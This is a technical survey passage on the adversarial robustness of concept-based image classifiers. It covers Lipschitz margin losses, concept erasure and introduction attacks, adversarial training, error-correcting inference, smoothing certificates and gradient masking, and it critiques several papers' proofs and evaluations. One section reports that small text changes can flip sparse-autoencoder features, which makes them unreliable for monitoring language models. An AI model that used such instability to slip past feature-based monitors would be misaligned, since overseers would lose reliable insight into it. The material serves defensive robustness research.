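Their calibrated Lipschitz-margin loss (CLL) is easiest to follow with two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and one score $f(x)$ whose sign gives the prediction. Let $K$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of $f$, computed as the product over layers. Then $s = y f(x)/K$ is a signed distance. When it is positive, no pixel change shorter than $s$ can alter the prediction. With $h$ as the sigmoid, the loss is equivalent to

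$$-\log h\!\left(\frac{s - \epsilon}{\sigma}\right) + \lambda K^2, \qquad \sigma = \frac{\epsilon}{\log\big((1-p)/p\big)}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the desired margin, and $p$ sets how much slack the loss gives to samples inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary. Ordinary margin losses in effect fix $\sigma$ at 1. The next table shows why that works badly for a small margin. It gives the first term of the loss for $\epsilon = 0.15$. (The values follow from the formula and are not experimental results.)

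| Signed distance $s$ | CLL, little slack ($p = 0.001$) | CLL, more slack ($p = 0.1$) | Uncalibrated, $K = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (on the boundary) | 6.91 | 2.30 | 0.77 |
| 0.15 (at the margin) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.62 |

The uncalibrated loss is nearly the same for a sample on the boundary as for one at twice the required distance. It therefore does little to push samples out of the margin, and Losch and colleagues observed samples remaining there. CLL increases the difference in loss between these two cases, and $p$ controls how sharply the loss separates them.

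Because $s$ has a sign and does not depend on the scale of the scores, CLL also avoids the failure described earlier for SPECTRA.

Losch and colleagues report that replacing the loss in existing Lipschitz training methods raised certified robust accuracy, the share of images that are classified correctly and provably safe, by several percentage points, while clean accuracy stayed the same or improved. They also report the best deterministic L2 certificates at the time on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, two sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes.

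They trained models to predict classes, but the two-class loss would also suit a concept layer, where each concept is a yes-or-no prediction with its own sigmoid, and would give each concept its own guarantee. For example, a "curved beak" value of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of 2.2. If that score has a Lipschitz constant of 2, no pixel change with a norm below 1.1 can push the concept below 0.5. This guarantee covers the explanation itself, whereas a class certificate would let the concepts change as long as the class stayed the same. A concept defined as the distance to a stored prototype has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the space where the distance is measured, so certificates for prototype models can build on the same idea.

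Limiting the Lipschitz constant may also steady explanations computed after training. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) compared networks on CIFAR-10 and found that almost all the explanation methods tested gave significantly more consistent results when the network's Lipschitz constant was 1. Those methods explain an ordinary classifier, so the result only indirectly supports limiting the Lipschitz constant of a concept encoder.

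### Attacks that change the explanation and keep the class

Neither a slope penalty nor a layer limit requires an attack during training. Sinha and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained the encoder on images designed to corrupt its concepts. They first defined three attacks, each of which alters the pixels within an L-infinity budget and tries to keep the predicted class unchanged:

- Erasure lowers one concept that the model considers present until its value falls below 0.5. They ran it separately for every present concept.
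- Introduction raises the concepts that the model considers absent.
- Confounding does both at once.

Each attack is a white-box search. At every step it computes the gradient of a weighted sum of two terms, one for the targeted concepts and one for keeping the class unchanged. It then changes each pixel by 0.0001 according to the gradient's sign and clips the pixel values to the range 0 to 1. The search ends when the class changes, the budget is used up or the steps run out.

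| Attack | Maximum steps | Weights on the concept terms | Weight on the class term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Introduction | 5,000 | 5 | 1 |
| Confounding, birds and digits | 5,000 | 10 for absent concepts, 5 for present ones | not stated |

The budgets are 0.2 for the bird photographs, 30 for digits and 10 for knee x-rays. The bird budget is more than six times the usual 8/255 for colour photographs, so it allows fairly large changes. The other two make no sense for pixels between 0 and 1 and presumably refer to a different scale.

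The published settings for the erasure attack can't all be correct. A thousand steps of 0.0001 move a pixel by at most 0.1, which is half the bird budget of 0.2, so raising the budget should have no effect. But Sinha and colleagues report that erasure on the joint model succeeds for 65% of concepts with a budget of 0.2 and for 99% with a budget of 0.4. The pseudocode also has a sign error, so as printed it raises the score of the concept it is supposed to erase.

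### Robust Concept Learning

Their defence, Robust Concept Learning (RCL), is a form of adversarial training. For each training image $x_i$ with annotated concepts $c_i$, an inner loop starts from the clean image and repeats the step

$$\tilde{x}_i \leftarrow \tilde{x}_i + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}_i}\, l(g(\tilde{x}_i), c_i)\big),$$

where $l$ is the concept loss. The result should stay within an L-infinity budget of the original. This is the same kind of search as PGD, but it tries to make the concepts wrong instead of the class. The outer loop then updates the network to minimise

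$$\sum_i \big[\gamma L_Y + \lambda L_C + \alpha L_{\text{adv}}\big], \qquad L_{\text{adv}} = l(g(\tilde{x}_i), c_i).$$

$L_Y$ and $L_C$ are the usual class and concept losses on the clean image. The last term trains the encoder to also predict the annotated concepts for the attacked image. Sinha and colleagues think the attacks succeed because the training images leave large gaps. For example, the photographs of black-winged birds do not cover every size and shape. The perturbed images are meant to fill some of these gaps.

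RCL-Joint trains the encoder and the head together throughout. RCL-Hybrid follows a schedule in two halves:

1. For the first half of the epochs, the head stays frozen and only the encoder learns.
2. For the second half, both parts learn at a lower learning rate. On the birds, the rate falls from 0.01 to 0.005.

The schedule is a compromise between class accuracy and resistance to attack. Joint training gives better class predictions, but Sinha and colleagues expected its concepts to be easier to attack because the class loss can tie them to spurious features.

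The pseudocode defines the adversarial term differently, as the *class* loss on the attacked image. That version would reward the encoder for preserving the class even if the concepts were wrong. It also fits poorly with the hybrid schedule, because in the first half it would train the encoder to suit a head that had not learned anything yet. The experiments therefore more likely used the version in the text. The paper doesn't give the inner loop's step size, number of steps or budget, and the pseudocode has no operation that enforces the budget.

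The loss weights also complicate the comparison with undefended models. On the birds, joint training gives the clean concept loss a weight of 0.001 and the adversarial term a weight of 1. If the adversarial term is a concept loss, RCL-Joint differs from the plain joint model not only because it trains on attacked images but also because it gives concepts about a thousand times more weight. A joint model trained on clean images with a concept weight of 1 would separate the two effects, but the paper doesn't include one. Sequential training is a rough substitute, because its encoder learns from the concept loss alone.

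### How much RCL reduced the attacks

Sinha and colleagues attacked 500 random test images from each dataset and averaged the results over three training seeds. They skipped images that the model misclassified or whose concepts it predicted poorly. Poor prediction meant a concept accuracy of 60% or less on birds and digits, or a root mean square error of 0.6 or more on x-rays.

| Model | Bird concepts erased | Bird concepts introduced | Bird concept overlap after confounding | X-ray concepts erased | Average x-ray change after confounding |
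|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 66% | 33% | 0.20 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Sequential | 56% | 30% | 0.23 | 54% | 1.06 |
| Hybrid | 59% | 31% | 0.25 | 54% | 0.70 |
| RCL-Joint | 32% | 13% | 0.49 | 5% | 0.0058 |
| RCL-Hybrid | 23% | 23% | 0.54 | 1% | 0.0019 |

"Introduced" is the number of new concepts as a percentage of those originally present. The overlap is the Jaccard index, which is the number of concepts present both before and after the attack divided by the number present at either time. An overlap of 1 means no change. X-ray concepts are continuous, so a concept counts as erased if its value changes by more than 2.

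Erasure on the birds is 34 percentage points lower with RCL-Joint than with the joint model. The sequential model is only 10 points better than the joint one, so the attacked images probably explain most of the drop, and heavier weighting of the concepts explains a minor part. On the digits, erasure similarly falls from 67% to 18% under RCL-Hybrid.

The hybrid schedule is harder to judge. RCL-Hybrid beats RCL-Joint on erasure but does worse on introducing bird concepts, and there is no RCL-Sequential to show whether the second half of the schedule helps or hurts robustness. The results also don't consistently support the claim that joint training makes concepts more vulnerable. On x-rays, confounding changes the sequential model's concepts almost twice as much as the joint model's.

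The 23% rate for bird concepts introduced under RCL-Hybrid is doubtful. A second table in the appendix gives 7% for the same attack and budget, and only 12% at twice the budget and 14% at two and a half times. A larger budget should not make an attack less successful, so 23% looks too high. The 7% may also be wrong, because it is listed with a retention rate of 61%, and the table for confounding has the same pair of numbers. Both figures are below the joint model's 33%, but whether RCL-Hybrid is better than RCL-Joint depends on which figure is used.

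RCL-Hybrid keeps its advantage on erasure at larger budgets. With a budget of 0.5, the attack erases 99% of the bird concepts on the joint model and 36% on RCL-Hybrid. On the x-rays, doubling the budget leaves RCL-Hybrid's erasure rate at 1%.

Two features of the test may make RCL look more robust than it is. First, each model is attacked only on images that it handles well, so the test images differ between models. RCL models misclassify more clean photographs than the others do, so the images left for them are probably easier. Second, the attack stops when the predicted class changes. If an RCL model's predicted class changes more readily, the attack stops sooner and the model's concepts appear more stable. Sinha and colleagues do not report how many attacks ended for this reason.

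On the joint model, an ordinary attack on the class erased only 1% of bird concepts, while the erasure attack erased 66%. The same stopping rule explains this gap, because the ordinary attack's search stops as soon as the class changes, before many concepts can cross 0.5.

### How close the test attacks are to the training attack

RCL's test attacks resemble the one in its inner loop:

| | Inner loop in training | Attacks in testing |
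|---|---|---|
| Access | full gradients | full gradients |
| Step | sign of the gradient | sign of the gradient |
| Starting point | clean image | clean image |
| Norm | L-infinity | L-infinity |
| Aim | make all concepts wrong | erase, introduce or do both |
| Predicted class | free to change | must stay the same |

Confounding is the test attack closest to the inner loop, because both lower the concepts that are present and raise the ones that are absent. The main difference is that confounding must also preserve the class, which restricts the attacker. Erasure is a better test of whether the robustness carries over, because the inner loop never concentrates on a single concept.

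Sinha and colleagues report no results for attacks that start from random points, attacks that avoid gradients, or perturbations measured in another norm. Their results are good evidence that RCL resists attacks similar to those used in its training. The near-zero changes on x-rays could mean that the encoder is steady, or that its gradients no longer guide the attack effectively.

### Learned concepts in language models

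Concept encoders for language models have a related problem. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts a language model's internal activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. It learns without concept labels, and people name the features afterwards from the texts that activate them. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tests how stable these features are on three open models from the Gemma 2 and Llama 3 families.

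In most of the settings tested, very small changes to a text could alter a large part of the set of active concepts. The language model's activations still carried the text's general theme, since linear probes for the theme missed it at most 4.5 percentage points more often after the change. The instability therefore seems to come largely from the autoencoder, not the language model.

Harmless rewording also changed which concepts were most active, with an overlap of only 66–73% before and after, although it did not switch any of the individually tracked concepts on or off. Li and colleagues conclude that these representations may be unsuitable for monitoring a model without a way to filter out the unreliable part. They do not take this as a reason to reject sparse autoencoders, and note that the usual training methods include no objective for robustness.

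The Lipschitz limits described above would not transfer directly to this type of autoencoder, because the versions tested use a function that has jumps. The paper doesn't discuss this problem. Each autoencoder is a single linear layer followed by this function, which sets most values to zero. One version, Top-K, keeps only the $k$ largest values. With $k = 1$, it turns (1.00, 0.99) into (1.00, 0) and (0.99, 1.00) into (0, 1.00). The inputs are 0.014 apart and the outputs are 1.41 apart, and the ratio between these distances grows without limit as the two values in each input approach each other.

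A function that jumps at a cut-off has no finite Lipschitz constant. Penalising the layer's weights can limit how far the values move before the cut-off is applied, but not the jump itself. To prevent jumps, training would have to keep active features well above the cut-off and inactive ones well below it, much as a margin loss keeps samples away from a decision boundary.

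## Inference rules and certificates that tolerate wrong concepts

The defences so far try to prevent an attacker from changing the concept values, or to keep the changes too small to matter. Another approach assumes that some concepts will be wrong and changes how the model combines them, so that the intact concepts can outweigh the corrupted ones. How well this works depends on how much the concept patterns differ between classes.

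### Correcting attribute errors

Weixin Chen and Han Zhao take this approach in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*. A neural probabilistic circuit (NPC) is a relative of the CBM. Instead of separate concepts for "red" and "blue", it has one attribute, colour, and a recogniser gives a probability to each possible value. In place of a linear head it has a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that can return the probability of each class given any pattern of attributes. The NPC averages over all patterns $a$:

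$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} \Big[\prod_k P(a_k \mid x)\Big]\, P(y \mid a).$$

Suppose an attack on a photograph of a no-entry sign makes the recogniser classify the colour as blue instead of red. The probability moves to the pattern (blue, circle, slash). The data may contain no sign with that pattern, so the circuit has little basis for assigning it a class and may assign the wrong one.

Chen and Zhao's robust version, RNPC, keeps the trained recogniser and circuit and changes only the way they are combined:

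1. Collect the attribute patterns that are common in the data and assign each to its most probable class. Let $V_y$ be the patterns of class $y$.
2. Find the minimum distance $d$ between patterns of different classes, counted in differing attributes (the Hamming distance).
3. Set the radius to $r = \lfloor (d-1)/2 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down.
4. Give each class a neighbourhood $N(y)$ that contains its own patterns and every uncommon pattern within $r$ attributes of one of them.
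5. Add up the recogniser's probability over each neighbourhood and score the classes by

$$\text{score}(y) = \sum_{y'} P\big(a \in N(y') \mid x\big) \sum_{a \in V_{y'}} P(y \mid a).$$

Error-correcting codes use the same radius. If every pair of codewords differs in at least five places, a message with two errors is still closer to the original than to any other codeword.

One of the test datasets, MNIST-Add5, has $d = 5$ and therefore $r = 2$. Each image shows five handwritten digits and the task is to predict their sum, but only ten digit patterns ever occur. One is 6 3 7 4 6, with the sum 26, and another is 9 8 1 7 7, with the sum 32. An attacker who wants to turn the first into the second has to make the recogniser misread three digits:

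| Recogniser reads | Digits that differ from 6 3 7 4 6 | Digits that differ from 9 8 1 7 7 | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 3 7 4 6 | 1 | 4 | 26 |
| 9 8 7 4 6 | 2 | 3 | 26 |
| 9 8 1 4 6 | 3 | 2 | 32 |

The same holds when the recogniser returns probabilities. Suppose an attack cuts the probability of the correct digit to 0.05 in each of the first two positions and leaves it at 0.99 in the other three. The exact pattern 6 3 7 4 6 then has a probability of 0.002. Its neighbourhood still has a probability of 0.97, because it includes every reading with at least three correct digits.

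The scoring formula also favours classes with more patterns. If the circuit is certain about the class of every common pattern, a class's score is its neighbourhood's probability multiplied by the number of its patterns. Three of the ten patterns in MNIST-Add5 add up to 26 and only one adds up to 32, so an attacker can change 32 to 26 by moving just over a quarter of the probability. One of Chen and Zhao's tests is consistent with this bias. When they enlarged the radius to 5, every neighbourhood covered all patterns, so the image no longer affected the prediction, and accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack. A model that always answers 26 would get about 30%. Dividing each score by the number of patterns would remove the bias.

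### What the theorems establish

Chen and Zhao measure robustness by how far an attack within a given pixel budget can shift the class probabilities, averaged over images. They measure the shift by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes and is at most 1.

For the NPC, they prove that this shift is at most the sum of the shifts in the individual attributes' probabilities, assuming the attributes are independent given the image. They conclude that a probabilistic circuit, unlike a linear head, adds no vulnerability of its own. But the proof uses only the fact that the class probabilities for each pattern add up to 1, so the same bound would hold for a simple lookup table.

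For RNPC, the shift in the prediction is at most the largest *relative* change in any neighbourhood's probability. This bound is weak for unlikely classes. If a neighbourhood's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01, the relative change is 9, so the bound is at least 9, which is uninformative because the shift cannot exceed 1.

A third theorem compares the two models. It again assumes that the attributes are independent, and also that the recogniser satisfies $\epsilon$-differential privacy. Here, this means the recogniser is randomised and no attack within the budget can change the probability of any attribute value by more than a factor of $e^{\epsilon}$. With $K$ attributes and $\alpha = e^{K\epsilon} - 1$, the shift is at most $\alpha$ for RNPC and at most $\alpha$ times half the number of possible patterns for the NPC. Five digits have 100,000 possible patterns, so the NPC's bound is 50,000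 times larger.

That gap comes from a loose step in the proof, which allows every pattern's probability to change by $\alpha$. Differential privacy allows a change of only $\alpha$ times the pattern's own probability. Those probabilities add up to 1, so the changes add up to at most $\alpha$, and the NPC's shift is at most $\alpha/2$. This bound, which is not derived in the paper, is half the bound for RNPC. Chen and Zhao also claim that both of their bounds can be exact at once, but in their example some patterns rise from zero probability, which differential privacy forbids.

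The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer RNPC, and it also implies little about the experiment meant to support it. That experiment uses $\epsilon = 0.5$, which makes $\alpha$ equal to 3.5 with three attributes and 11 with five.

The counting argument is a better reason to expect an advantage. If at least $K - r$ attributes keep high probabilities for their correct values, the right neighbourhood keeps most of the probability. This guarantee holds in attribute space, but a limit on pixel changes doesn't limit how many attributes an attacker can corrupt.

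### How RNPC performed

The experiments use four datasets, which Chen and Zhao built so that the classes would be far enough apart:

| Dataset | Attributes | Classes | Minimum distance | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Add3 | 3 digits | 10 | 3 | 1 |
| MNIST-Add5 | 5 digits | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| CelebA-Syn (generated faces) | 8 facial features | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| GTSRB-Sub (traffic signs) | colour, shape, symbol, text | 4 | 3 | 1 |

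The attacker has white-box access and tries to make the recogniser misread chosen attributes. The main attack is 50-step PGD with an L-infinity limit of 0.03 to 0.11 for digits and signs and 0.01 to 0.05 for faces. Chen and Zhao also ran PGD with L2 limits of 3 to 11 on the digits and 1 to 5 on the faces, and a Carlini-Wagner attack with only ten steps per search.

RNPC helped most on the digits. With one digit of MNIST-Add5 under attack at the L-infinity limit of 0.11, the recogniser almost always misread it. The NPC's accuracy fell below 40%, while RNPC's stayed above 80%. At the L2 limit of 11, the NPC's accuracy fell below 60% and RNPC's again stayed above 80%. One wrong digit is within the radius of 2, so RNPC's remaining errors suggest that the attack often disturbed other digits too.

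RNPC's advantage was largest when the number of attacked digits did not exceed the radius, and it tended to shrink beyond that. Within the radius, RNPC beat the best other model by up to 45 percentage points on MNIST-Add3 with one digit attacked, and by 37 points on MNIST-Add5 with two digits attacked.

RNPC and the NPC performed almost identically on the faces, and both were highly robust. They also performed alike on the traffic signs, but there their lead over the other concept models disappeared as the attacks grew stronger. Chen and Zhao traced this to correlated attributes. Every diamond-shaped sign in their data is white, so a recogniser can learn to judge colour by shape, and an attack on one attribute then corrupts several. Training the recogniser on images with one randomly chosen attribute under attack reduced this spread and made both models more robust.

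The digit datasets are an unusually easy case for error correction. In the published lists, no two patterns share a digit in any position, so a single correctly read digit identifies the whole pattern. Real classes are often much closer together. In the full traffic-sign dataset, some signs differ in only one attribute, which gives a radius of zero.

Chen and Zhao suggest enlarging the radius by repeating attributes in the annotations. Repeating an attribute three times turns a difference of one into a difference of three, which gives a radius of 1. But if the copies share a recogniser, an attack that causes it to misread the attribute produces three errors at once, which is more than the radius allows. New attributes would help more if an attacker can't corrupt them together with the old ones, but they require more annotation.

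### Repairing the explanation

Even when RNPC gets the class right, the attributes it displays may be wrong. *Factor Graph-Based Interpretable Neural Networks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) addresses cases where the class is right but the explanation is wrong. The erasure, introduction and confounding attacks of Sinha's group produce such cases.

Their model, AGAIN, checks a CBM's output against logical rules. Some rules link two concepts and others link a concept to a class. A rule can require two things to occur together or require exactly one of them to be true. Each rule has a weight between 0 and 1, and a factor graph records which concepts and classes each rule connects. For a given class, the probability of a set of concepts is proportional to

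$$\exp\Big(\sum_i w_i \psi_i\Big),$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of rule $i$, and $\psi_i$ is 1 if the concepts satisfy the rule and 0 if they break it. AGAIN flags an explanation when its probability is no more than a fraction $\theta$ of the highest possible value. If the concepts can satisfy all the rules at once, this is the same as flagging every explanation whose broken rules have a total weight of at least $\ln(1/\theta)$.

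Take a hawk whose "curved beak" an attacker has erased, and two invented rules. A hawk goes with a curved beak (weight 0.9), and exactly one of "curved beak" and "straight beak" is true (weight 0.6). The attacked explanation contains neither beak, so it breaks both rules, with a total weight of 1.5. With $\theta = 0.5$ the cut-off is 0.69, and AGAIN flags the explanation. It then tries changing the concepts in each rule:

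| Change | Gain in satisfied weight |
|---|---|
| Add "straight beak" | 0.6 |
| Add both beaks | 0.9 |
| Add "curved beak" | 1.5 |

The largest gain restores the curved beak. AGAIN then passes the repaired concepts to the head for the final prediction. (The paper's text applies this search to the rules that the explanation satisfies, but its pseudocode applies it to the broken ones, which makes more sense.)

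On the bird photographs, AGAIN flagged at least 97% of the perturbed explanations. The following results are for the largest perturbation, of a type that the adversarially trained model had not seen:

| Model | Rule satisfaction score | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained CBM | 39.7 | 80.4% | 59.6% |
| CBM with rules between concepts only | 85.0 | 83.5% | 59.4% |
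| AGAIN | 92.1 | 93.9% | 59.6% |

AGAIN has an advantage in the first column because its repair step directly maximises rule satisfaction. It also leads on concept accuracy, which is the fairer test, but it doesn't improve species accuracy.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the repair relies on the predicted class, so a wrong class leads to a wrong repair. If the model mistakes the hawk for a crane, the rules for cranes may remove a curved beak that the encoder had recognised correctly. Even when the class is right, a rule that every hawk has a curved beak makes the explanation describe a typical hawk, whether or not the beak is visible in this photograph. The test counts such a repair as correct when the annotations are majority votes within each species, as in the most widely used version of the bird data. If no rule covers a concept, an attacker can change it without being flagged.

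Li and colleagues also derive a lower bound on AGAIN's concept accuracy, which improves as the graph grows. The derivation assumes optimal rule weights and uses an inequality for independent variables, although rules that share concepts are generally not independent. The bound concerns average accuracy under a distribution of perturbations, so it does not certify accuracy on any single image.

### Separating relevant concepts from the rest

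An attacker can also change the content of a picture in ways that shouldn't affect its class, for example by adding snow to a photograph of a dog. *SSCD* (Nguyen, Thaker et al., ICLR 2026) defends against such attacks by separating relevant concepts from everything else.

They ask a large language model for visual concepts that matter to the task. A vision-language model then maps the image and the concept phrases to vectors in a shared space. Sparse coding expresses the image vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors plus a remainder. A linear classifier receives only the concept weights, so the remainder, which ideally includes the snow, does not affect the predicted class.

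How well the separation works depends on the directions of the vectors. Suppose the relevant concepts lie along the first two axes of a three-dimensional space. If snow moves the image vector along the third axis, the whole change goes into the remainder. If snow moves it by (0.3, 0, 0.95), the first concept can change by up to 0.3. The separation gives no protection against an attacker who can move the image vector along a relevant concept. Nguyen and colleagues give a theoretical argument for why sparse coding can separate irrelevant content, and report that the method compares favourably with other defences on ImageNet, but they don't claim a certified radius.

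### Certificates by majority vote

Randomised smoothing can certify almost any classifier, including a complete CBM. It adds random noise to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the most frequent class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, then no change to the input shorter than

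$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can alter the vote. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With $\sigma = 0.10$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the two values are 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.05 × 2.56 = 0.128.

The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of the classes. A change to the input shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the worst arrangement has flat class boundaries perpendicular to that shift. In that case, a shift of length $R$ lowers the probability of class A to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - R/\sigma)$ and raises the probability of class B to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + R/\sigma)$. Setting these equal and solving for $R$ gives the formula. In the example, a shift of 0.128 brings both probabilities to 0.5.

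In practice, the probabilities are estimates from a finite number of votes, which limits the radius. Zhang and colleagues use 1,000 noisy copies and 95% confidence. With ten classes, even a unanimous vote only shows that $p_A$ is at least 0.994, so with $\sigma = 0.10$ the radius can't exceed 0.25. More noise raises the limit but usually makes the vote less clear.

The guarantee covers small changes to whatever the noise was added to. Zhang and colleagues add it to the latent code, the list of numbers from which an image generator draws a bird, so their certificate covers small changes to that code. It does not cover small changes to a photograph's pixels, which may not correspond to any small change in the code. Adding noise to the pixels instead would give a pixel-space certificate by the same formula. In either case, the certificate applies to the vote, not to the original classifier or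 the concepts behind the class.

Smoothing could also protect the concepts. For a single concept, the vote is between "present" and "absent", so the example above gives a radius of 0.128 for a concept found in 90% of the noisy copies. The smallest radius across all concepts would cover the whole explanation, if the confidence level is adjusted for the number of concepts.

### Certificates that count concept flips

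Because Gaussian noise doesn't suit yes-or-no concepts, Zhang and colleagues also use Bernoulli smoothing, which flips each concept independently with probability $\rho$ before the generator produces the image. The certificate gives the number of concepts an attacker can flip without changing the vote.

For example, suppose there are two classes, $\rho = 0.2$ and an attacker who flips one concept. Before the attack, the noise leaves that concept at its original value in 80% of the copies and flips it in 20%. After the attack, the proportions are reversed. Suppose class A wins 95% of the vote before the attack. In the worst case, those votes include all the copies with the original value, whose share falls from 80% to 20%. The other 15 points come from copies with the flipped value, whose share grows fourfold. Class A therefore still wins after the attack, with 20% + 4 × 15% = 80% of the vote.

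If the attacker flips two concepts, the calculation has three groups:

| Concepts flipped by the noise | Share before the attack | Share after the attack | Part that votes for A in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 4% | all |
| 1 | 32% | 32% | nearly all |
| 2 | 4% | 64% | none |

Class A keeps only 35% of the vote, so the certificate covers one flip but not two. Lower noise requires a larger vote share. To certify one flip when there are two classes, $p_A$ must exceed 87.5% with $\rho = 0.2$ and 97.4% with $\rho = 0.05$.

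This certificate holds in the generator's concept space. If it certifies one flip, the majority vote stays the same whichever concept an attacker flips, even if the flip makes the bird a different species. The classifier's answer for a single picture can still change. The certificate does not cover pixel changes or edits to a CBM's own concept layer.

Certifying a prediction against edits to the concept layer doesn't require smoothing if the head is linear and each concept is either 0 or 1. Each flip changes the lead over a rival class by a known amount, so a program can sort the flips by how much they reduce the lead and count how many it takes to reach a tie. The smallest count across all rivals is the exact minimum number of flips needed. In the earlier example, a hawk with a curved beak and short legs, at (1, 0), leads the crane by 3. Flipping "curved beak" reduces the lead by 3 and flipping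 "long legs" reduces it by 4, so a single flip can overturn the prediction.

### Prototypes and Lipschitz limits

Prototype classifiers have a margin that is easy to calculate. They store one or more example points, called prototypes, for each class and assign a new input to the class of the nearest prototype. If the nearest prototype is at distance 1 and the nearest prototype of another class is at distance 3, the input can move by up to 1 in any direction without changing class, because each distance changes by at most the length of the move.

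In *Adversarial Robustness by Combining Prototype Models with Lipschitz Training* (ESANN 2026), Khalid and Paaßen put such a classifier on top of an image network. They prove the familiar rule for this combination, that a safe distance of $\epsilon$ in the network's output space gives a safe pixel distance of $\epsilon/L$, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant around the image. In the example, $L = 2$ would give a safe pixel distance of 0.5.

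The difficulty is establishing $L$. For each training image $x$, Khalid and Paaßen create one neighbour $y$ by adding Gaussian noise, and penalise the network $\varphi$ by

$$\max\big\{0,\ D(\varphi(x), \varphi(y)) - L\, d(x,y)\big\},$$

where $d$ measures distance between images, $D$ measures distance between the network's outputs, and $L = 1$. This is much cheaper than adversarial training, but random neighbours rarely lie in the directions that an attacker would choose. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a network stretches one direction tenfold and ignores the rest, its Lipschitz constant is 10, but it typically stretches a random change by a factor of only about 0.18. The penalty would almost always be zero. Training with it may make a network steadier, but a certificate needs a proven limit, such as the product of the layers' spectral norms.

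Khalid and Paaßen tested four model variants with FGSM on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, but didn't report certified radii. The variant that combined prototypes with the Lipschitz penalty was consistently the most robust. On the two photograph datasets, changes that a person would ignore could still alter the prediction, and Khalid and Paaßen call this level of robustness unsatisfactory for interpretability.

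Their prototypes are learned points without named concepts. A CBM could instead use the annotated concept vector of each species as a fixed prototype. For two birds with no attributes in common, whose vectors are 7.9 apart as calculated earlier, the safe distance in concept space would be at most 3.95. The head would have no weights that could be shrunk to inflate this distance. Similar species would have much smaller margins, and a pixel-space guarantee would still depend on the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

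## Whether the gains survive stronger and adaptive attacks

Sridhar's evidence that SPECTRA withstands attacks on photographs consists of one figure and two percentages. In the figure, a PGD attack of size 0.100 alters the tail of a black-footed albatross, and noise of size 0.400 alters the breast of a sooty albatross. The baseline model changes its answers to "least auklet" and "Laysan albatross", while the SPECTRA model keeps its answers. The paper contains no curve of robust accuracy, no AutoAttack run and no adaptive attack, which is an attack designed with full knowledge of the defence to target its weak point.

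### Two photographs and two percentages

Two photographs would be weak evidence even if Sridhar had drawn them at random. A model that withstands attacks on 22% of photographs has about a 5% chance of withstanding them on two random ones, so two successes can't rule out a robust accuracy that low. Sridhar instead chose these two as illustrations. If each model withstood half of all attacks, independently of the other, a quarter of the photographs would show the baseline failing and SPECTRA holding, and another quarter would show the reverse.

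Each panel shows one perturbed image and both models' outputs for it, so both models probably received the same perturbation. PGD computes a perturbation from a particular model's gradients, and Sridhar doesn't specify which model was used. If it was the baseline, SPECTRA was tested only against a transfer attack, which is usually much weaker than an attack that uses the model's own gradients.

The perturbation sizes are also hard to interpret. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.100 is over three times the usual 8/255. But networks pretrained on ImageNet usually receive pixels divided by a standard deviation of about 0.225. If the limit applies to those scaled values, it equals about 0.023 on the 0-to-1 scale, which is less than 8/255.

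The noise attack is probably the weaker of the two, despite its larger size. In the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, the effect of an adversarial change grows in proportion to the number of inputs $n$. The effect of noise grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, because random signs mostly cancel. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 colour values, so noise would be about 87 times less effective than an adversarial change of the same size. Noise of 0.4 would do about as much as an adversarial change of 0.005.

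Sridhar reports that attacks computed for a linear head work on nonlinear heads more than 85% of the time, and that 73% of attacks transfer between architectures. The paper gives no tables for these transfer rates, and its experimental section describes only one architecture, with a linear head. Both rates also depend on the length of the perturbation, since a longer one is more likely to defeat a second model. Because they measure how often attacks succeed, they are evidence that the linear analysis is relevant, not that the defence is strong. High rates would count against SPECTRA if it were among the target models.

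### How a model can hide its gradients

A failed gradient attack is convincing only if the gradients were informative. The flat part of a sigmoid can make a slope penalty misleading, and it can also leave an attacker without a usable gradient. For example, if the raw score for "curved beak" is 20 and a pixel change of size 0.01 would lower it to −5, that change would reduce the concept value from 1 to 0.007. But in the 32-bit arithmetic that most networks use, the sigmoid of 20 rounds to exactly 1, and its computed slope is exactly 0. PGD follows the sign of the gradient, which is also zero here, so the attack gets no direction from this concept. An attacker who uses the gradient of the raw score instead finds the change immediately.

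A gradient that is merely small does less harm to PGD, which takes the same step whether the gradient is 1 or a billionth, as long as the sign is right. Small gradients are a bigger problem for attacks whose steps are proportional to the gradient. If SPECTRA's training shrinks the head's weights, which is one possible explanation for its very large norms, such an attack would barely move the image.

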